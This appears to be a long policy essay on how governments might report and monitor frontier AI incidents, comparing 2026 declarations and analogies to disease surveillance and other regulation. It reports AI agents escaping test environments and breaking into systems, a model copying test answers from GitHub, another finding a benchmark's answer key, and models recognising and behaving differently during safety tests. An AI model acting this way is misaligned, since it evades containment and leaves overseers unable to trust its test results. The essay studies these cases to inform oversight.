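The first joint response was an open letter of 27 August from OpenAI and about 150 other technology companies. The letter, OpenAI's *Collective cyberdefense*, asks companies to share threat assessments with governments and security partners and to make the identities of AI agents traceable, but it sets no deadlines. If agents had been traceable, Hugging Face might have found out who had attacked it in less than five days. However, an agent that hides its tracks may also hide its identity.

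Between 21 September and 9 November, five further texts and arrangements followed that deal more directly with reporting:

| | Who is behind it | What to report | To whom | How fast | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission's president | Serious safety incidents | Other governments | Not stated | No |
| US–China channel, 25 September | The two governments | AI incidents | Each other | Nothing published | No known legal duty |
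| US reporting demand, 10 October | The White House's AI task force | Security incidents involving a company's models | Federal authorities and those affected | Immediately | Described as an obligation, with no stated penalty |
| Scientists' letter, 13 October | More than 400 scientists | Containment failures | A proposed international body, and later the public | Not stated | No |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine states and nine companies | Serious cyber and control incidents, and early signs of serious harm | Governments and companies, in any direction | "Timely" | No |

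None of the proposed alert systems specifies a deadline in hours or days. The EU's Code of Practice, with its limits of 2 to 15 days, and the health treaty, with its limit of 24 hours, remain far more precise.

### The Call for Control and the US–China channel

The prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call as world leaders arrived in New York for the UN General Assembly. The list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names but covers 20 countries, because Finland has two names, its president and its prime minister, and another belongs to the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Press reports credit the statement to 21 or 22 countries.

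The leaders want governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents", but they do not define a serious incident or name an office to receive the reports. The institution that the Call asks UN members to explore could convene states over a model's capabilities before the model has harmed anyone, but as Hindustan Times points out, the Call sets no thresholds for doing so.

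Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the absent powers. The United Kingdom, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, so their absence in September probably did not mean they rejected the idea of shared reporting.

Economic officials from the United States and China meanwhile discussed a channel of their own on 20 September, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the two sides pledged further talks on AI safety. On 25 September, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI. As far as the public record shows, neither government has published a definition of an incident, a time limit or the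 name of the office that would answer.

Such a channel would be most valuable if, for example, an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese officials might reasonably suspect an American state attack, and a quick, credible explanation could prevent retaliation. No such case occurred in 2026. A channel between two governments does much less for the rest of the world, because neither has promised to tell countries such as Australia or Kenya what it learns from the other.

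### The American reporting demand

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI. Five days earlier, Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising internal evaluations, outside audits and reviews by their boards. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, nothing published in the days after the announcement gave the task force a role in enforcing that accord.

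On 10 October, days after the news about the false murder report, the task force demanded that AI companies report incidents immediately, repair the damage, and cooperate with affected organisations and law enforcement. It called this a national security obligation and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. RMF24 notes that the statement specified no penalties, and UA.News reports that it named no way to check compliance.

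TRT Haber prematurely treats the demand as the end of voluntary reporting. A week later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, was still describing a reporting process under development. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, which implies that reporting was not yet mandatory. The task force has until about 1 February 2027, 120 days after its creation, to send recommendations to the president.

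The demand may still change what companies do. The same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and few developers will want to test its warning that it will not tolerate late reports. Officials also want information from sources other than the companies. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes the task force's vice chair, Scott Kupor, on possibly using outside auditors, who would report to company boards while the government could still check their work.

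The reports go to Washington, which is a problem for other countries. The task force told Anthropic to be transparent with everyone affected and with the public, which could include a foreign government. But the task force was making demands of companies, and the United States has not promised to forward reports. Since the director of national intelligence heads the task force, some of what it collects may well become secret.

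### A public registry of escapes

In an open letter published on 13 October, scientists called for the reports to go to an international body. The letter had 406 signatures when Arab48 covered it a day later and 499 by 19 October, according to InfoCom. The signatories come from 34 countries and include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes their three recommendations. Organisations that build or test models capable of hacking should keep them disconnected from outside networks at first. An international body should then standardise safer ways of connecting them, and should record containment failures. Security incidents that involve such a failure "must be reported to the body and eventually made public".

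A containment failure is a narrower trigger than a "serious incident" and easier to apply. A developer has to establish whether the model reached something outside its permitted environment, which its records should show, but does not have to judge how serious the consequences were. The trigger also covers harmless escapes, which are probably more common than harmful ones and reveal the same weaknesses. But it would miss harm by a model that stayed within its permissions. For example, UK AISI's own incident in July might not count, because the testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access.

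Publishing "eventually" is a sensible compromise, since describing a weakness before it is repaired would help attackers. But the letter sets no deadline for publication, and a company would probably prefer a long delay. The letter also has no legal force. Its signatories propose that governments and experts develop the body together, and no government had created it by December 2026.

### What the Paris signatories promised

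President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video link. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) lists the US treasury secretary among them, although the United States did not sign the resulting declaration, known as the Paris call.

BetaKit reported six countries and ten companies as signatories, but the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published the next day, lists nine of each. The countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. BetaKit's list lacks Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which may have joined after the first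 announcements.

OpenAI, which developed the attacker in the July incident, and Hugging Face, which was the victim, both signed the promise. Google and Meta did not sign it, though dpa-AFX reports that both disclosed hacking incidents of their own.

The signatories' wording on reporting is weaker than the news coverage suggests. ABC Color describes a commitment to strengthen early warning and the notification of serious incidents. The signatories do say they are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alerts essential. In the more detailed paragraph, however, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements, agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing timely information. They also see value in exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help, but they do not decide to create one. Libnanews' *International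 security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions.

The Declaration goes further than the other texts in two ways. Its signatories want to report "material precursor signals" of grave harm, as well as serious cyberattacks and "AI control incidents". A precursor signal could be a near miss, which the EU's Code leaves out of its incident reports. The governments also commit to offering employees and others confidential channels for raising concerns without fear of retaliation. An employee who knows when a company really discovered an incident could settle the kind of question that the Philadelphia case raised.

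According to Libnanews, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to raise the subject at the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027.

### A common form from the OECD

Before governments can agree on how to classify incidents, as the Paris signatories want, they need common terms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has worked on this for several years. In 2024 it published a definition of an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

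- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD calls an event an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. The distinction between an incident and a hazard is close to that between an accident and a near miss.

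The OECD followed this in February 2025 with *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, which lists 29 items a report could contain. Only seven are mandatory, so that an authority with little information can still file a usable report. The rest cover details such as who was harmed, in which industry, and what the system was doing. Countries that collect these items can merge their records even if their laws require reports of different events.

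The framework provides a form for reporting incidents, but no company has to fill it in, and the OECD has set no deadline for doing so. The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which uses software to search news articles, much like watching the press for rumours of a disease outbreak. The monitor can pick up an incident only after a journalist has written about it, so it could not have warned Australia during the 84 days.

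### The Medicare case under each text

If all of these texts had been in place on 18 June, Australia might have learned of the access sooner, depending first on how serious the case was. Under the OECD's definition, the case was an incident if, for example, the access violated a privacy law. If the agent only opened unpublished statistics and nobody was harmed, it was a hazard, and a country that counted only incidents might have left it out.

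The Call would have helped little. Australia signed it, but the leaders asked governments to share reports with each other, and in June OpenAI had the relevant records. The American government, which is not part of the Call, may have known nothing. The US–China channel would have had no role.

The American demand fits the case best. Under it, OpenAI would have had to tell federal authorities and the portal's operator as soon as it noticed the access. This assumes the task force wants companies to notify foreign victims too, which seems likely from its language but is untested.

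Under the scientists' proposal, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to the registry if the agent got out of a test environment that should have confined it. The letter does not specify whether the registry would then have told Australia directly or only published the case later.

OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration, but Australia did not. The case looks like a "control incident", since an agent under test accessed files it had no permission to see. Even if it was not serious, it arguably qualified as a precursor signal, and the attack on Hugging Face three weeks later strengthens that reading. But a company that has only recognised the value of timely reporting can wait 84 days to report an incident without clearly breaking its word.

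The case also shows a weakness in any rule that escalates incidents by the size of the harm. An intrusion into a statistics portal is a small matter for one country. It mattered more internationally because agents from the same developer might enter other systems for the same reason, and the owners of those systems could not know this. The decision to pass a warning across borders should therefore depend on whether the cause could recur elsewhere, as well as on how much damage the first case did.

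### Are the cybersecurity channels enough?

Many people in the field doubt that AI incidents need their own reporting system. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. According to Arab48, he thinks the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not in themselves evidence of existential danger. The letter's signatories partly agree, describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

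If an internet connection left on by mistake caused the harm, the remedy is to switch it off, and computer security already has ways to share the lesson. National response teams exchange warnings across borders. Researchers report software flaws confidentially and publish them once they are fixed, and many countries require organisations to disclose data breaches. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues for building on these mechanisms. The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, who would have to file the reports under any new system, so it has an interest in the answer. But duplicate reporting would be a real burden, because a company in the middle of an emergency might have to describe the same break-in to several offices on different forms.

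Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects for nearly the opposite reason. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that governments have lost control of the companies, not of the technology, and that a world agreement would take years while the companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could instead enforce existing European rules and laws against hacking now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Such penalties would probably make developers isolate their tests more carefully. They would also give a developer that finds an old break-in in its records, as Anthropic did, a strong reason to keep quiet.

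The Hugging Face case supports the sceptics, because the victim noticed the attack, investigated it and warned the public within a week, all by ordinary means. Those means were not enough in the other two cases. Data breach laws generally require the organisation whose systems or data were accessed to report the breach, but it cannot report a breach it has not noticed. At least two of the companies that Anthropic's models broke into learned of it from Anthropic, and Australia apparently depended on OpenAI in the same way. A law requiring developers to notify their victims would close much of this gap without a new international body.

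It would not cover escapes without a victim. InfoCom describes one by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model got around the limits of a test environment based on UK AISI's testing framework and copied the test answers from GitHub, a public code-sharing site. No private data leaked, so a cybersecurity team would have had little reason to pass the case on. But laboratories in other countries use the same framework, and they would need to know that a model had escaped a similar environment and that its test score might be worthless.

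Toby Walsh, a signatory of the letter and chief scientist of the University of New South Wales' AI institute, agrees with LeCun that basic precautions could have prevented some of the breaches. He draws the opposite conclusion about reporting, and compares the proposed body to air accident investigators, according to Arab48. Most air accidents have ordinary causes, such as a worn part or a misread instruction, and investigators publish them so that every airline can check for the same fault. On this view, a report is more useful when the failure is ordinary, because other laboratories are likely to be making the same mistake.

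The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, expects the engineering needed for reliable containment to take years, while models' abilities advance much faster than computer security. If it is right, even well-run laboratories will continue to have escapes after the obvious mistakes are fixed, whereas LeCun's view implies that reports should fall quickly as developers tidy up their test environments. A registry with a fixed definition of an escape would help to settle this, provided that it also recorded how many test runs each developer carried out, since three cases in 141,000 runs is a far lower rate than three in a thousand.

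Walsh also points out that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulation. In October, for example, Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI, as El Cronista reports, but his task force was demanding immediate incident reports.

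## Where the comparison with disease surveillance holds and where it fails

Walsh models an AI incident registry on the work of air accident investigators, who study one crash at a time. Researchers who want to follow many models over a long period have borrowed from public health instead. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) compares tools that track a model's performance to surveillance of disease rates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies statistical methods from epidemiology to AI incidents.

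The comparison works much better at some of the six steps from case to alarm than at others:

| Step | Infectious disease | Frontier AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a case | Common definitions, usually a known population | Competing definitions, often no figure for total use | The need is the same, but AI has less to work with |
| Obtaining a sample | A swab from one of countless patients | Private property of a few firms, which can change or withdraw it | Poorly |
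| Testing | A virus cannot recognise a test | A model sometimes can | Well for positive results, poorly for negative ones |
| Pooling results | Shared methods, anonymous patients | Shared methods, identifiable competitors | Well for methods, poorly for confidentiality |
| Deciding | Fixed meetings, sometimes a vaccine | Fixed meetings are possible, but there is no vaccine | Well for the schedule, poorly for the remedy |
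| Raising an alarm | The source may lose by reporting | The source may lose by reporting, and copies spread at once | Well, but with less time |

There are sound basic reasons for the comparison. Influenza viruses and frontier models both change faster than a yearly report can follow, and both cause harm across borders. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, argues that countries struggle to constrain AI on their own but cannot escape its effects. Australia's experience with the Medicare portal fits that description.

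### Cases without a total

A count of cases means little without a total to compare it with. If a clinic finds 20 cases of influenza, officials need to know whether it tested 40 patients or 400. Using data from the OECD's monitor of news articles, the World Internet Conference reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 to more than 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. With this nearly twentyfold increase, incidents per use would have roughly doubled if AI use grew tenfold, or halved if it grew fortyfold. Journalists may also have become more interested in such stories, which would raise the count without any change in the risk.

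Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and it also records how many miles the cars drive themselves. If collisions rose from 20 to 30 a year while the distance grew from one million to three million miles, the collision rate would still fall from 20 to 10 per million miles.

Abraham and colleagues had no such record for fraud with deepfakes, which are convincing fake images or recordings of real people. They estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a much weaker substitute. Because such estimates are rough, the researchers want experts to declare which of six phases a type of incident has reached. The phases range from no recorded cases to rare and under control, and include rapid expansion, in which incidents grow faster than use. Health agencies made similar judgements from incomplete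 data during COVID-19.

There is demand for such declarations. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, claimed in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline called the post a study.

For frontier models, even developers' and institutes' own records are hard to compare. Anthropic recorded three break-ins in about 141,000 test runs, or roughly 2 per 100,000, while UK AISI's 10 in 122 is a rate nearly 4,000 times higher. Most of the gap is probably because UK AISI had given its agents open internet access and counted any unauthorised action, not just break-ins.

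### A sample that its owner can change

An influenza virus mutates by chance, and nobody knows until a laboratory detects the change. AI surveillance has an advantage here, because a developer changes its model on purpose and knows when the new version will be ready. A law can therefore require an assessment before release, as the EU's rules do for some changes. But the developer may not know what its changes will do. In July 2026 OpenAI described failures by a new model that the company's tests had missed. Its staff found them only when they used the model, though still before anyone outside the company did.

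Private ownership makes AI models harder to monitor than viruses. A government can withhold virus samples, as Indonesia did, but it cannot alter the virus or stop a neighbouring country from finding it in a patient. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the model and prevent outsiders from getting it elsewhere. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting Anthropic's strongest class of model or a weaker one under the same name. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of fallback to the weaker model was 100%, so a tester who attributed that score to the stronger model would presumably have been wrong. Anthropic then withdrew the product under American pressure, so the testers could not simply take another sample.

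The small number of frontier developers makes surveillance easier to set up but more vulnerable to a single withdrawal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that having so few developers makes development more visible to the law without a large expansion of the state. A surveillance body could cover most of the frontier with perhaps ten agreements, while the influenza network needs more than 150 laboratories. But if one of five leading developers stops cooperating, no other developer can supply its models, whereas neighbouring clinics can fill the gap when one clinic stops sending swabs, because their patients probably carry the same viruses.

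### When a model recognises the test

Even with full access, a tester may not see how a model behaves in ordinary use, because frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) found that all 12 models it studied could do this much better than chance. Among the closed models, each company's newest was better at it than its older ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to close to the American level within a few months.

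Published rates at which models say they are being tested vary widely. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), six OpenAI models said so in 57 to 84% of runs of one safety evaluation and in 5 to 23% of comparable real tasks. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark on the safety of models that control robots, reports rates of 19% in single exchanges and 6% in longer tasks.

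These figures count only recognition that appears in a model's output, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that such rates may be unreliable. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects results from Anthropic that also suggest this. In one evaluation, about 9% of a model's transcripts mentioned being in a test. In two other evaluations, researchers found internal signs of recognition in 26% and 16% of cases, compared with under 1% of real conversations. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

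A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for surveillance only if it changes what the model does. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that such recognition had already influenced some results, but the feared effect, better behavior during tests, does not always occur. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases when it suspected a test and in 39% when it didn't, although recognition had no systematic effect on outcomes overall. By contrast, OpenAI's six models performed worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

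A possible reason is that the models misjudged what was being tested. The test measured whether they respected warnings, and they succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed this correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The study matched tests with real tasks only approximately, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

Developers publish much less about how recognizing a test changes a model's behavior than about how often models recognize one. Anthropic reported that this recognition shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 to 36% for earlier models. It gave little or no indication of whether those choices were safer, as cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). An informal experiment in peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026)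 suggests that a related model cheats much less when the prompt mentions a benchmark, but peralice calls the result very tentative.

### What a negative result is worth

A model that breaks into a server during a test can break into servers, whatever it believed at the time. Good behaviour shows how the model behaves in that test and perhaps not much more. Li and colleagues therefore treat results from a test that the model can easily recognise as only conditionally valid.

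In a hypothetical example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes (secretly works against its instructions) in 5% of test runs and passes because the safety limit is 10%. But if the test setting lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. Even a thousand test runs would not correct this error, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the rate in the test setting.

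Positive results can mislead too. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. This took impressive research skill, but the score did not measure how well the model would answer an ordinary user's question.

Medical laboratories also get false negatives. The first tests in the 2026 Ebola outbreak missed the virus because they were for a different strain. But a laboratory can estimate how often a test misses a virus by using it on samples known to contain that virus. AI researchers are developing a rough equivalent. They train a model, called a model organism, to have a hidden trait and check whether their tests reveal it. Nobody knows how closely such a model resembles one that acquired the trait by accident.

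The closest precedent is in car regulation. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution mainly during them. Researchers had noticed the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, much as OpenAI compared its test with real tasks. Volkswagen's engineers designed the software to do this, but a model can learn to recognise tests without any developer intending it.

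### Pooling results from competitors

The case for shared methods carries over almost unchanged, as the Network's first exercise showed.

Confidentiality is harder to protect in AI surveillance than in disease surveillance because there are far fewer developers than patients. A health ministry can publish a district's total number of cases without identifying any patient. If only two developers report incidents and a surveillance body publishes the total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With five developers, a journalist may still guess which one was responsible for a high monthly total.

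Publishing the tests can also make them less useful. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that developers or models may adapt to known tests without becoming safer in general, and they recommend changing the tests and keeping some of them secret. Influenza laboratories have used the haemagglutination-inhibition test for decades without viruses adapting to it. An AI network needs stable tests to compare results from year to year, but these are also the easiest to prepare for.

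### Decisions without a vaccine

A fixed calendar would be as useful for AI as it is for influenza. But a committee that found a dangerous ability in a model would have no equivalent of a vaccine to order. It could recommend that the developer retrain the model, strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it, or that everyone else improve their computer security.

Some of these remedies work faster than a vaccine. OpenAI paused internal use of its new model and turned the failures into new tests. It says that models that improved on those tests also behaved more safely in use. A company can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, but not an open-weight one, so a finding that would lead to a quick repair of a hosted model may lead to almost nothing when the model is open-weight.

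The lack of an AI equivalent to a vaccine also weakens the incentive to share. Under the influenza framework, countries share viruses and can expect some vaccine in return. A developer that hands over its model gets no comparable benefit, and a country without a testing institute may receive only warnings.

### Less time for the alarm

A new influenza variant usually takes months to spread, as subclade K did, so countries far from the first cases have time to prepare. A new model can reach users in most countries on the day of its release, so no country gains time by watching others first. Copies of a model are also identical, so a trick that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably work on all of them. The most useful warning about a model therefore comes before its release, when only the developer and its chosen testers have it.

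That makes the developer's willingness to report even more important. Its position resembles South Africa's after the discovery of Omicron, because reporting mostly helps others but harms the one who reports. A company may lose customers to a competitor that kept quiet about the same problem. Reports of dangerous abilities are a partial exception, since they also advertise how powerful a model is, while reporting an outbreak brings a country no similar benefit.

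Publishing a finding about an AI model can help people misuse it, a risk that is much less common in health. A notice about cholera in a port doesn't help anyone cause cholera. When UK AISI reported that DeepSeek's V4-Pro complied after a few repeated requests, both defenders and anyone who wanted to misuse the model learned how weak its safeguards were. Health researchers occasionally face this problem, for example with studies of how to make a virus spread more easily. In AI, it applies to many ordinary test results, which is a good reason to tell affected organisations before the public.

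### Three rival comparisons

Other fields have dealt with some of the problems that epidemiologists don't have. Advocates of AI oversight most often suggest drug safety, nuclear inspections and banking supervision:

| Point of comparison | Infectious disease | Drug safety | Nuclear safeguards | Financial supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known organisations make the changes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
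| Total exposure is on record | Usually | Usually, as doses sold or given | Usually, as declared material | Yes, in accounts |
| Trouble can spread within a day | Rarely | No | No | Yes |
| The subject may behave differently under examination | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publication can cause harm | Sometimes, through travel bans | Sometimes, if patients stop treatment | Yes, if it reveals weapons knowledge | Yes, if it starts a bank run |
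| Usual remedy | Treatment, isolation, sometimes a vaccine | Warning, restriction or withdrawal | Diplomatic pressure, sometimes sanctions | Larger financial reserves |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for adverse-event reporting, in which a government collects reports of harm from companies and others after a product is in use. It cites the American systems for drugs and vaccines as examples. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) adds that such reports can lead to restrictions for the people most at risk. In 2021, for example, reports to the US vaccine system helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Several countries then advised young men to take a different vaccine or wait longer between doses.

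Drug safety is a better comparison than disease surveillance for deciding how to respond to a harmful model. A drug, like a model, comes from a known company, and a regulator can require a warning, restrict its use or take it off the market. The comparison is weaker for detecting the harm. A patient knows which medicine they took, but Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. A drug also keeps the same formula, while a model can change, and regulators review trials before anyone can sell the drug. Most countries have no such approval for frontier models, so they would have to rely more on reports made after release.

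The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to verify states' declarations about their nuclear material. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar agency for frontier AI. He points out that training needs huge, visible data centres, and that governments could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. Many steps in the production of advanced chips depend on only one to three firms, while the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. Under his proposal, countries that did not accept the agency's standards could not import advanced chips.

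This is the best guide to obtaining a sample, since it assumes that the owner may refuse or cheat. It also offers a reason to cooperate, whereas disease surveillance mostly relies on goodwill to obtain samples. But Belfield acknowledges that his case would be much weaker if developers needed less computing power or could spread training over many sites. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that part of this is already happening, because models gain ability from more computing time per answer. In his example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations of training in one design might need only 10^24, or 1% as much, in another that does more work when it answers, so an inspector who looked only for the largest training runs would miss the second model.

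Ansari also assessed 20 ways of monitoring, checking or restricting models in use, and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Uranium is also easier to monitor than a model because it can't be copied. Inspections designed to catch cheats may discourage the voluntary reports that early warning depends on.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly examined banks one at a time and paid too little attention to the risks that banks shared. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, sees the same weakness in AI oversight. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may work on similar models elsewhere, and a review of one company would not reveal this. He proposes that developers report in a standard form, without having to disclose trade secrets. National authorities would apply shared standards, much as they apply the Basel Committee's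 banking rules. Companies whose failure could endanger the whole sector would face stricter requirements.

This model deals with pooling better than disease surveillance does, because bank supervisors routinely combine confidential data from a few large competitors. Its weakness is measurement. Banks report in money, while Mehta has to construct a unit called effective compute-at-risk:

ECAR = C × A × R

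A model's score is C × A × R, where C is its effective training compute. A measures its autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry, and R measures its reach relative to the most widely used one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with a C of 10^26, an A of 0.8 and an R of 0.5 scores 4 × 10^25. If the developer has isolated the model and sets R at 0.01, the score falls by a factor of fifty, to 8 × 10^23.

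The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, so their R score before the attack could have been very low. Mehta anticipates this by setting a minimum R for highly capable models, but he calls it a small floor, so it would still have understated the danger. He also gives less weight to tests with limited access. An hour with a model's full internals counts as one hour, and an hour with only the public interface counts as 0.2, although he stresses that these weights are placeholders. Politics can also undo such arrangements. The United States tightened its rules for designating systemically important financial firms in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026.

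The alternatives of drug regulation, nuclear inspection and bank supervision all start from something the authorities already know about, such as an approved drug, a declared site or a licensed bank. Disease surveillance can start with a few unexplained deaths. The attack on Hugging Face was just as unexplained at first, and none of the three alternatives would have offered an obvious place to begin.

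## How a standing network could be designed

No single field has a complete design for monitoring AI models, so a standing network would have to combine parts from several. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new international AI bodies, from scientific panels to agencies that enforce restrictions.

### One agency or linked institutes

In September 2026 a group of leaders asked UN members to consider a new international body for frontier AI. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested a US-led standards body that would independently test the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026).

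With a single agency, each developer would need only one access agreement, all results would come from the same methods, and only one site would have to contain the agents under test. But an error in the agency's methods would mislead every country, and whoever controlled it could cut off everyone else. Hassabis's plan would give that control to the United States, which blocked British access to new models for part of 2026.

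*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) calls consolidation premature. It argues that a distributed system keeps working when one part fails, and that overlapping efforts act as experiments, some of which will succeed. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) draws a similar lesson from computer security. The Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet in 1988, and the first response was uncoordinated. Response teams then multiplied across countries and industries, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST let them exchange information without putting anyone in charge of them all.

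The comparison with response teams is weak on access, as Komaitis partly concedes when he notes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. A response team could examine the computers on its own network, but an institute in Nairobi, however expert, cannot examine a model on a Californian server unless the developer agrees. Linked institutes are still a more practical start than a new agency with real powers, because ten members already cooperate in the Network and the agency would need a treaty.

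The network would need a small central office to keep records and answer urgent calls. *Safer together*, which summarises a study by The Future Society, compares three ways to host it. Rotating the office among members shares the influence but loses continuity with every move. A permanent office in one country is steadier, though the host may dominate. An office inside the UN or the OECD would have more credibility with countries that have no institute, but would probably react slowly. Rotation is a poor way to run an office that must answer urgent calls, though it may suit the chairing of meetings. The OECD looks like the best host, since it already has a common incident form and a monitor of news reports, although China is not a member.

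### Who belongs

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, propose three tiers of membership:

| Tier | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Votes, leadership of working groups, all shared resources |
| Associate | Countries at an early stage of work on AI safety | Working groups and some resources, no vote |
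| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, universities, companies | A role in particular projects |

The tiers keep sensitive material among members that can protect it, but they rank countries by testing ability and ignore how exposed each one is. India is one of the largest AI markets. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* reports that the government announced an institute in January 2025 but did not advertise for a director until May 2026. India would presumably start as an associate, alongside countries with far fewer users. A better design would use the tiers only for votes and test material, and send alerts to every country.

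China is the hardest case. Adan and colleagues suggest making it an associate, or admitting particular Chinese institutions as observers, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which built a widely used testing platform. Britain set a precedent in 2023 when it invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings at Bletchley Park. The main objection is that details of hacking tests, or of ways to bring out a model's full abilities, could help a rival. But a network without China would have little information about unreleased models from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. China also promotes its own organisation and may not accept a junior place in another.

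A narrower exchange seems more realistic. Both sides could share incident definitions and warnings while keeping their test tasks private. Adan and colleagues class incident definitions as very low-risk information.

The network would let companies join technical working groups, but not groups that set its priorities. It could also admit only companies that keep their published safety commitments, which would give companies a small reason to keep them.

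### Dividing the laboratory work

Few people know how to test frontier models, so if ten institutes each test everything, they will do much of it badly. *Safer together* says there is a case for specialisation, with one institute perhaps concentrating on incidents and another on technical tests. It also warns that relying on a partner could be very damaging if a political dispute ended the cooperation.

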